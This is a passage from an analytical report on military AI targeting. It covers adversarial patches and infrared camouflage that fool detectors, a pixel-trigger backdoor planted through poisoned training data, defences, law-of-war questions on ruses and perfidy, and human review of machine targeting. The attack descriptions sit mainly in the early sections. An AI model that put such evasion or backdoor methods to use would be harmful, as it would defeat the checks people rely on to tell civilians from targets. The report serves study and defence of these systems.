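Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change the score by only about 0.02. People would hardly notice either change.

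A printed pattern covers only part of the scene, so the changes it makes usually have to be visible. It also has to work from many distances and angles. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled "rifle" with about 90 per cent certainty, even when they turned it around.

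An opponent can also act before the weapon exists, by tampering with its training images. In a *backdoor* attack, software trained on the tampered images learns to respond to a secret sign. In one experiment that Kwik describes, a program for reading digits worked normally until researchers added a single pixel in one corner of the image, and then it read every digit as an 8. Ordinary tests could miss a similar backdoor in a weapon, because the testers would not know which sign to try. If many weapons used the same model, one sign might affect them all.

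### From the screen to a vehicle seen from the air

Most published successes come from researchers pasting patterns into digital images. Two studies from 2026 compare such results with photographs of printed patterns.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed two patterns to deceive YOLOv3, an older detector whose inner workings they knew. One pattern was for a car's roof and the other for strips on the ground around it. On screen, the strips lowered the detector's score by an average of 85.5 per cent and the roof pattern by 72.6 per cent. Random patterns in the same places lowered it by 21 and 29 per cent.

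Outdoors, the roof pattern did better than the strips. From about 40 metres above a street, it cut the average score by 66 to 80 per cent, while the strips cut it by 57 per cent for one car and 25 per cent for another. From a drone 60 metres above a car park, the roof pattern cut it by 25 to 79 per cent. Woo and Lee think small errors in placement and changes of viewpoint made the strips less effective, whereas a pattern on the roof moves with the car.

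A detector may still find a car after its score drops. Cutting a score of 0.9 by 25 per cent leaves 0.68, which would pass many thresholds, while an 80 per cent cut leaves 0.18. The physical results include no random sheet of the same size for comparison, so some of the drop may have come from covering much of the roof. The table of these results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

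Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the limits that printing imposes. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46 per cent less vivid than requested. They then designed two-metre decals for the tops of vehicles, some limited to printable colours and some not, and tested them on simulated aerial images. They subtracted the success rate of an ordinary decal of the same size from each decal's success rate.

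The printable colours weakened the pattern against some models and strengthened it against others, but the type of model mattered more than the colours. Against one program that labels every pixel, the printable pattern hid vehicles 60 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal did. Against the four detectors that draw boxes around objects, neither version of the pattern gained more than 2.6 points over the decal. Any object of that size on the vehicle would have produced between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against those detectors.

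The success rate also depended on height. Against another pixel-labelling program, it fell from 69 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres, probably because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern's detail. Demonstrations on a single image can therefore mislead. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, every pattern hid the vehicle in its image, but a single pattern meant to work on all vehicles, heights and angles succeeded on 42 per cent of the same images.

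For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without the decals, at distances scaled to match a drone's view. In the 21 pairs of photographs that fell within the simulated range of heights, the decals never stopped the detector from finding a vehicle. This doesn't prove that the pattern fails in practice, because with no successes in 21 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent. The photographs also came from only seven camera positions, and counting those as seven attempts would raise the upper limit to about 35 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

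### Infrared patches and camouflage clothing

A pattern for a thermal camera has to change how strongly a surface radiates heat. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, attached such patches to people and counted how often a detector missed them. They also built an electrically controlled panel that can switch between patterns. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

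| Pattern | Indoors | Countryside | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general | 94.5 | 82.4 | 52.8 |
| Fixed, made for the countryside | 93.3 | 91.2 | 31.0 |
| Fixed, made for the city | 93.7 | 68.6 | 80.4 |
| Switchable panel, countryside pattern | – | 82.4 | 41.7 |
| Switchable panel, city pattern | – | 68.6 | 56.3 |

These physical results are much stronger than those for the model vehicles, but they depend heavily on the background. A soldier who walked into a city wearing the fixed countryside pattern would lose most of the benefit. Switching patterns on the panel helps, although even its better city pattern worked only slightly more often than the fixed general one. In the main tests, the camera was only 2 to 8 metres away. An attack drone comes that close in its last moments, but a surveillance drone usually stays much farther off. The success rate also varied with the detector, from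 24 per cent against one model to 86 per cent against another in digital tests.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, presents patterns designed to deceive a detector while looking to people like ordinary military camouflage. On computer-generated people in dark clothing, the detector's average precision was 0.70 with random versions of the pattern and 0.26 with optimised ones. Changing the colours removed most of the effect, so fading or mud might weaken it too. The study did not test real clothes.

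These researchers usually had a copy of the detector or one like it. An enemy in the field would often have less information, but could get a copy by capturing a weapon.

### What defences cost

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) finds that defences tend to work against particular attacks and that none stops them all. One early method, defensive distillation, cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95 per cent to under 0.5 per cent. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated it with new attacks designed against it. A defence therefore needs to be tested by people who know how it works and are trying to break it.

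Using several sensors can make a weapon harder to deceive. A wooden decoy launcher may look right to a camera but be too cold for a thermal sensor or give the wrong radar return. The benefit depends on how the weapon combines the readings. Suppose an opponent can deceive each of two sensors half the time, independently. If the weapon fires only when both indicate a target, a false target draws fire 25 per cent of the time, but a real one escapes 75 per cent of the time, because deceiving either sensor is enough to protect it. If one sensor's indication is enough to fire, the two percentages are reversed. Requiring agreement protects civilians better, but the weapon misses more real targets. The additional sensors also add weight, use power and cost money.

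Tracking a target over time can help expose a deceptive pattern, since a pattern on a shirt may stop working when the wearer turns or folds the cloth. Woo and Lee suggest checking for detections that change oddly from frame to frame, and for unusual patterns on vehicles, but they tested neither check. A ship's gun may have to fire before there is time for longer tracking, and tracking won't expose a good decoy, because it looks the same in every frame.

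In adversarial testing and training, developers attack their own system and add the patterns that fool it to its training images. This often makes the system somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and developers have to repeat it as opponents invent new patterns. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that defences based on detecting sharp detail would be less effective against printable patterns, because patterns that still work when printed and seen from a distance tend to be smoother, but they did not test this.

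No army seems to have published what such defences cost in a fielded weapon, or how many lawful targets it misses because of them.

### Ruses and perfidy

Deception is generally lawful in war. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits *ruses*, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and false information. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*, which means leading the enemy to believe that they are legally entitled to protection, or legally required to give it, with the intention of betraying that belief. The article's examples of perfidy include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

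Article 38 also forbids improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and similar emblems, and deliberate misuse of the flag of truce. Article 39 forbids using the flags or uniforms of neutral states, and bars soldiers from wearing enemy uniforms during attacks or to shield or assist military operations.

A wooden decoy launcher is a ruse, and so is a pattern that stops a detector from recognising a tank. A gunman who pretends to be wounded and then shoots the soldiers who come to help commits perfidy.

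Feigned surrender is harder to classify legally when the enemy is a machine. If a drone spares anyone with raised hands, soldiers could raise theirs until it flies away, then pick up their rifles. This abuses the protection given to people who surrender, but it falls outside Article 37's ban unless they use the trick to kill, injure or capture someone. The same seems true if soldiers dressed as civilians walk up to an empty robot tank and blow it up, because the article's wording does not cover destroying equipment.

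### Whether anyone can betray a machine's confidence

Kwik considers a pattern on sunglasses that makes an autonomous weapon classify soldiers as Red Cross staff. If the soldiers exploit this error to kill, they commit perfidy only if they have betrayed an adversary's confidence. One could treat the weapon as an extension of its user's will, so that deceiving the weapon deceives the user. Kwik prefers to read "adversary" as a human being, since a machine only carries out its program and cannot be fooled. The case for perfidy would be stronger if a human operator cancelled a strike because of the false label.

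Kwik's reading follows ordinary language, but it would weaken the rule as machines take over more decisions. People decided that the weapon should spare Red Cross staff, and they relied on the enemy not to abuse that choice. If enemy soldiers exploit it to kill, the army may remove the safeguard, and real medics will be in more danger. The ban on perfidy is meant to prevent that harm, so it makes sense to count the people who chose the safeguard as the ones betrayed.

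Intent would still limit the rule. Soldiers who know that the sunglasses stop the weapon from firing, but not what label the weapon assigns to them, would not intend to invoke the Red Cross's protection. Article 38 may not apply either, because a pattern that people see as meaningless is not a red cross. Painting a real red cross on an ammunition lorry would violate that article even if only a machine saw it.

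Soldiers could also make surveillance software count dozens of imaginary civilians around an arms depot, so that a strike would seem excessive. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger, though he thinks the opposite could be argued.

### When the deceiver becomes the attacker

Deceptions can also redirect fire onto civilians. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines an occupied town guarded by autonomous guns. The occupier's enemy hands out turtle figurines at the market, with shells patterned so that the guns classify them as rifles. The guns then kill dozens of people carrying the figurines home. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was an attack on civilians, carried out through the occupier's guns, and violated Article 51.

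That conclusion is fairly easy to accept because the killing was intended. The law is less clear when an army uses a pattern only to make enemy drones waste their shots and does not care whether the shots hit trees or buses. The *Oslo Manual* of 2020, written by a group of legal experts, makes someone who interferes with a weapon responsible as an attacker if they choose its new targets or intend it to strike civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they merely foresee that it will become indiscriminate, they may breach other duties of care but do not take on an attacker's duties.

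Kwik goes further and argues that reasonably foreseeable violence is enough to make the deception an attack. The deceiver must then distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, for example by using the pattern when few civilians are nearby. His main reason is that the weapon's user often cannot detect such a pattern before it takes effect, so the deceiver may be the only person able to protect the civilians. Tampering with training data is less likely to count as an attack, because the deceiver seldom knows when or where the enemy will use the system. Using a backdoor is more likely to count as one, because the deceiver chooses when to trigger it.

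William Boothby, a former British air force lawyer, is more cautious about deflection. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), he accepts that a state probably becomes the attacker if it takes full control of an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm. If the state only deflects the missile without choosing a new target, he thinks it may be difficult to call that an attack, because the violence still comes from the state that fired. He notes that electronic warfare in Ukraine already makes missiles miss their targets, and that many cases fall between deflection and full control.

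A British deception from the Second World War illustrates the difficulty with Kwik's test. Britain fed Germany false intelligence to draw its bombs away from their intended targets, and some fell on civilian neighbourhoods. If foreseeable harm were enough, Britain might count as having attacked English homes, which seems odd. But it is reasonable to ask whether a deception will cause excessive civilian harm, and a diversion that saves more people than it endangers should pass. Kwik's test suits a pattern placed in a market, where the deceiver chooses the place and time, better than it suits a jammer operator with seconds to stop a missile.

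Even if the deceiver becomes the attacker, the weapon's user must still monitor it, make it resistant to known tricks and intervene when it goes wrong. Kwik limits this duty to deceptions that the user could foresee and identify.

### Emblems that machines can read

If deception makes appearances unreliable, protected people could carry signs designed for machines to detect. Additional Protocol I already allows medical units to use lights, radio signals and electronic identification in addition to the visible emblem. A drone could pick up a radio signal even if its camera cannot resolve an armband.

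If a protective emblem were broadcast as a simple signal, an enemy could record it and replay it from an ammunition lorry. A cryptographic signature could prove that a recognised authority had issued the emblem, but not that the device sending it was still on the right vehicle. A weapon could compare the signal with its other sensor data, although an ambulance and a lorry full of shells may look alike from above. If fighters copied the emblem often, commanders would be tempted to ignore it. Using it perfidiously to kill or seriously injure someone is a war crime, which may deter some people.

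The most advanced current project, described in ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, is a digital emblem meant to protect the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations from cyber operations. *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for a technical standard. The project's second phase began in Geneva in July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). The emblem could protect a hospital's records, but it is not designed to help a drone identify a medic among the men in a trench.

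Marking protected sites could also help an enemy who wants to attack them. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that people might have had the same fear about ambulances when states adopted the red cross in 1864, but that visibility had protected them. This gives some reason for optimism about attackers who want to obey the law, but a beacon would reveal a clinic's position to those who don't. The digital emblem's cost is still unknown, and some organisations may be unable to afford it.

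Most people who need protection would have no emblem. Suppose 50 medics in a district carry beacons and 1,000 villagers do not. Software that spares anyone with a beacon would help the medics but not the villagers. If its designers treated the lack of a beacon as evidence that someone was a fighter, the villagers would be in more danger than before.

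## What a human reviewer adds before a strike

Armies often respond to worries about false alarms, old records and decoys by promising that a person will check before any weapon fires. How much this check helps depends on when the person makes it and what they can find out beyond the machine's output.

### When a person can judge

As SIPRI pointed out in 2021, people set up an autonomous weapon on assumptions about the circumstances of a later strike. A person could notice a mistake at several points:

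| Point of judgement | Errors a person can catch | Errors that get past |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the target profile | A poor sign, such as treating every armed man as a fighter, or a missing class, such as medics | Anything particular to one place or day |
| Activating the weapon in a given place and time | A setting where the profile is unreliable, such as pasture where shepherds carry rifles | Unexpected arrivals, and changes of status after activation |
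| Approving each target | A hoe that software classed as a rifle, or a man who already has his hands up | People the software never flagged, and changes after approval |
| Supervising with power to stop | A strange pattern, such as repeated strikes on people with crutches | A strike too fast to stop, or any strike after the radio link fails |

In the case of the shepherd with a rifle, the lawyers who review the profile could insist on a better sign of status than a weapon. The commander who activates the system could ask whether anyone grazes sheep there in May. Someone approving each target might notice the flock if the picture is wide enough to include it, while a supervisor would have to be watching at the right moment to see it. But if a flawed software update made the drones mistake crutches for rifles, the lawyers and the commander would have no reason to suspect it. A person approving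 each target could notice the error the first time the system selected a man on crutches.

Only approval of each target requires a human to make a judgement about the particular person before every use of force. But reviewers usually look only at what the software has flagged, so if a program counts the civilians near a target and misses a child, they will see no alert to question.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

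*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because no alarm sounded. The Patriot crews who had learned to trust their software are a military example. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes as an example, though the ship's system tracked the airliner correctly but did not identify it as civilian.

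Both tendencies depend on people's experience with the machine. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which people responded less to alerts from a system that often raised false alarms. They also lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even when it was perfect on hard ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

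This is a problem in the trench example, where about 600 flags were right for each one that was wrong. A reviewer there would correctly approve target after target and might have stopped paying close attention by the time the medic appeared. In the town, where most flags were wrong, reviewers would be used to rejecting flags, but they might start to dismiss real fighters too.

Some people doubt that a machine should be giving advice at all. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants often doubted the robot's moral understanding even when they agreed with its suggestion. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Distrusting a computer's moral advice seems reasonable, but distrusting a correct altitude reading for the same reason would be a mistake.

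### Experiments on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

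People with a little background in AI were the most likely to defer to it. Their predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also changed their answers about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Difficulty covered both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so this doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

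A participant who changed an answer was not necessarily making a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Some changes corrected a mistake and others introduced one. Among people with low practice scores, corrections rose from about 50 per cent of these changes to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. So knowledge of AI may help people decide when to defer, as well as how often.

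Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, they measured how often people switched to a wrong answer on AI advice:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all scored trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
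| Estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets also paid more attention to how the adviser was described. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when they were told it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they were told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. For the young members of the public, the description made almost no difference.

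Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training caused the gap between the cadets and the public. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They also knew more about AI, got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and took the test three years later. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background.

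They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that training may not reduce undue distrust. That figure looks too high, because the trial counts suggest that it includes every case in which the advice was right and the participant kept the same answer. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly would then count as having rejected the advice. The experiment is much better evidence about automation bias than about undue distrust.

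### Random advice about whom to kill

People deferred to a robot far more often in two simulations of drone strikes. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random.

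| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A humanlike manner made little difference. People still reversed 65.1 per cent of their answers when the adviser was a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement gave them no information.

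These results differ from the cadets' partly because the studies counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only where the robot disagreed, whereas the aircraft figures include trials in which the adviser repeated a mistake the participant had already made. The cadets also had the aircraft and a guide in front of them to check, while the drone participants had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished, which gave them little basis for rejecting a confident second opinion. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that future tests should use people with relevant expertise.

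One remedy they suggest is to make people deliberate before they receive the machine's advice. This may help, but their own participants had unlimited time to think, committed to an answer first, and still reversed most of those answers when the robot disagreed.

### Trained people checking machine calls

Expertise helps reviewers resist a wrong suggestion, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. They saw each full image along with a suggestion that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,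 the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

Smith and colleagues studied a task closer to checking targets for a weapon. They recruited active-duty US personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats, and analysed results from 36 of them. Software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. When rested, they accepted about 27 per cent of the false cues and rejected about 22 per cent of the correct ones. They found 79.4 per cent of the targets with the software's help and 78.7 per cent without it, so the cues had no clear benefit. The cues did not save time either.

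The operators then stayed awake for about 24 hours and repeated the task at night and the next morning. They found as many targets as before and did not accept more false cues. But their confidence in their own false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6. Commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. The tired sessions always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the damage from lack of sleep.

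None of these experiments varied how many targets a reviewer had to handle at once, so they say little about workload as such.

### A second reader in the town

The detector in the invented town flagged 19 fighters and, on average, 29.4 other people. Suppose a person must now approve each flag. The first three rows below use invented figures for the reviewer, and the last uses the rates of the rested sonar operators, who were doing a different job.

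| Reviewer | Fighters approved | Others approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or someone who approves everything | 19 | 29.4 | 39% |
| Has separate information: keeps 95% of true flags, rejects 80% of false ones | 18.1 | 5.9 | 75% |
| Has only the machine's cropped image: keeps 95%, rejects 20% | 18.1 | 23.5 | 43% |
| Sonar operators' rates: keeps 78%, rejects 73% | 14.9 | 7.9 | 65% |

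A reviewer multiplies the odds that a flag is right by

share of true flags kept ÷ share of false flags kept

The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 for the reviewer with separate information and 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, for the one with the cropped image. A reviewer who rejects a fifth of all flags regardless of what they show has a ratio of exactly 1. That reviewer would prevent some deaths by reducing the number of strikes, but the remaining strikes would be no more accurate.

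The two hypothetical reviewers are both human and approve the same number of fighters. They differ only in how many false flags they can recognise. If the detector flagged a farmer because his hoe looks like a rifle in the image, a reviewer who studies the same image will probably make the same mistake. A second officer at the same screen would help little, for the same reason. A camera at another angle, or a call to someone who knows the farm, might reveal the error. An army therefore gains more from giving a reviewer independent information than from merely having a person approve the strike.

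That conclusion comes from the arithmetic, because none of the experiments compared reviewers with and without a separate source. The sonar operators also show that 20 per cent may be too pessimistic for trained people who can zoom out and measure what they see. But a better view of the same scene would not help with the armed shepherd, because he really is carrying a rifle.

Even the best reviewer in the table would approve strikes on about six people who are not fighters. A reviewer who approved 95 per cent of the true flags would have to reject about 97 per cent of the false ones for 95 per cent of approvals to be correct.

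### What a reviewer needs

- Enough time. At five minutes each, the town's 48 flags would take four hours. At 20 seconds each, the time officers reportedly spent on Lavender's names (Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of such hurried checks were probably wrong), they would take 16 minutes.
- A source that does not come from the same sensor or record. A second database copied from the first would only repeat its mistakes.
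- The machine's reasons, in a form that the reviewer can test. "Straight object, about 90 cm, held level" invites the question of whether it is a hoe, but a score of 0.91 does not.
- Authority to refuse without having to prove the machine wrong. Silence should count as refusal, or an overworked reviewer will approve targets by default.

Two papers offer some evidence about how a system should give reasons for its recommendations. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found that people in a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea made better use of an imperfect aid, and did better overall, if they learned beforehand what information it used. Showing a confidence estimate beside each recommendation did not help. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues studied people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles. Participants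 seemed to examine additional information more closely when the system made no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Withholding the recommendation to make people think harder may therefore not work by itself.

Definitions of *meaningful human control*, a common term in debates about autonomous weapons, include some of the same requirements. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that usually appear in these definitions: trained operators who receive clear information from the system, the means and time to intervene, a well-tested and predictable system, and a framework for accountability. None of the four requires the operator to have information from a source other than the system.

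Orders can undo good training. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from the operator's bias. An army could measure how well its reviewers perform by adding targets it knows are wrongly flagged to their queue during exercises and counting how many they reject. No army seems to have published such a figure.

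### When there is no link or no time

Hepworth and colleagues argue that if a weapon needs a continuous link to a person, the enemy can jam that link, and that waiting for a human decision gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

They are right about some weapons. A sailor cannot examine each missile in a salvo that will arrive in seconds, so people have to exercise their judgement earlier, when they write the profile and decide whether the airspace is clear enough to switch the gun to automatic.

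Jamming leaves more choices when a drone is used against people. An operator can approve a target while the link still works and let the drone complete the last seconds alone, as many drones in Ukraine already do, so the approval is only seconds old when the drone strikes. If the link fails before anyone has approved a target, the drone can hold fire. The enemy could then jam every drone to stop strikes the army was entitled to make, and the army's own soldiers could die because of the delay if they were under attack. But if a drone were allowed to choose its own targets after losing the link, residents would lose the protection of human review wherever jamming was heaviest.

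"Speed" can also mean the pace of a planned campaign, where no missile is incoming and the targets are often buildings. In that case, reviewers lack time largely because there are too few of them. If each of 1,000 targets needs half an hour of independent checking within a day, the work takes 500 hours, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army that saves so much labour can assign some of it to checking targets.

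### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with *meaningful human command*. They borrow from mission command, in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets them work out how. A machine would likewise receive its commander's intent and act alone within limits the army had already tested and certified. The commander would remain responsible for the outcome.

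They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly concealed one and tells it to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves the detour once the link returns.

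This is sensible for an ambulance, because the detour served the commander's purpose and stopping might have killed the patient. The same behaviour in an armed drone would be alarming, because the drone would be exceeding an explicit limit when nobody could object. A commander can approve a detour afterwards and accept a few lost minutes, but a decision made after a strike cannot save someone the drone shot by mistake.

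Hepworth and colleagues also make good communication one of the main requirements of the proposal, so that the machine can confirm that it has understood its orders and report problems. They acknowledge that researchers still lack a way to measure shared understanding between people and machines, and that commanders would need realistic practice with a system to learn its limits.

If meaningful human command were applied to targeting, people would exercise most of their judgement when giving the weapon its orders at activation, rather than when approving each target. That could work for a weapon sent to attack tanks on an empty plain, with a time limit and an instruction to hold fire outside its orders. In the town, a commander could give a perfectly clear order to "attack only fighters", but the detector would still flag the same 29 people, and nobody would look at them before the drone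 fired.

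## Rules in force and proposed rules on human judgment and on targeting people

Apart from the treaties on landmines, no treaty in force deals specifically with weapons that select their own targets. The general law of war applies to these weapons, but within its limits each government decides how much human judgment to require before one fires. The United States has published one of the more detailed policies on this.

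### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 working paper for UN talks, the United States said that the right level can differ between weapons, types of fighting and even functions of the same weapon. A commander who decides where and when to activate a weapon might therefore exercise enough judgment without seeing a target.

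Senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before forces receive it. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise the required judgment, that the weapon has passed realistic tests, and that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't finish within those limits must stop or get new instructions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review, but not the separate legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

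Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including a supervised gun that defends a ship against missiles, provided its targets are *materiel*, meaning objects. A weapon that selects people does not qualify for this exemption, even if an operator supervises it. American policy thus subjects the targeting of people to closer scrutiny but does not forbid it.

The officials decide before anyone knows where the weapon will be used. Although they could reject a detector that has no class for medics, they would have no way to foresee its use in a valley with many armed shepherds.

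The 2023 text still applied in the summer of 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the text's definitions needed an update.

### What a Senate committee would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the directive's central phrase more specific in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and require that autonomous weapons

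- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include ways to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data; and
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records could be the most useful of these for finding out why a weapon struck the wrong person. After a farmer's death, investigators could see whether the software had classed his hoe as a rifle, or had correctly recognised a rifle that he had a right to carry. The repository would also include mistakes that killed nobody, which armies can easily ignore. But investigators could not calculate an error rate from it alone, because it would leave out correct decisions.

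The draft is weaker on human judgment. A system that allows supervision may still operate when nobody is watching, and the association's summary mentions no requirement that the supervisor have information from a separate source. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The office that would have to check the weapons' performance in realistic conditions faced a two-thirds cut in its proposed budget.

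The draft binds the Pentagon only if Congress passes it and the president signs it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of uncrewed weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation the command needs.

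### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic argued publicly over who should set such limits. The military was using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks and wanted the right to use them for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position in a statement on 26 February. He called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and said that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. But he considered current AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

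Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, wrote the same day that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

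If both statements are accurate, neither side wanted Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon at that time. They disagreed about whether a contract should forbid it. The Pentagon can revise its own directive or waive the senior review, but it can't change a contract without the other party's consent. The Pentagon was reasonably concerned about letting a supplier decide what an elected government's forces may do in a war. But a supplier knows things about its product's failures that a buyer may not, and refusing to sell a product for work it can't do safely is ordinary commercial caution.

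Amodei's objection concerned reliability, so better models could remove it. The ICRC also objects on grounds that better models would not affect.

### What the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. Each rule addresses a different source of error:

| Proposed rule | Error it would help prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain | Behaviour that differs from what the tests showed | A detector keeps learning in the field and starts to class crutches as rifles |
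| Ban weapons that target people | Poor signs of status, and failure to recognise surrender or wounds | A drone attacks a shepherd because he is armed |
| Attack only military objectives by nature | Objects that have changed use | A bus that carried troops yesterday carries civilians today |
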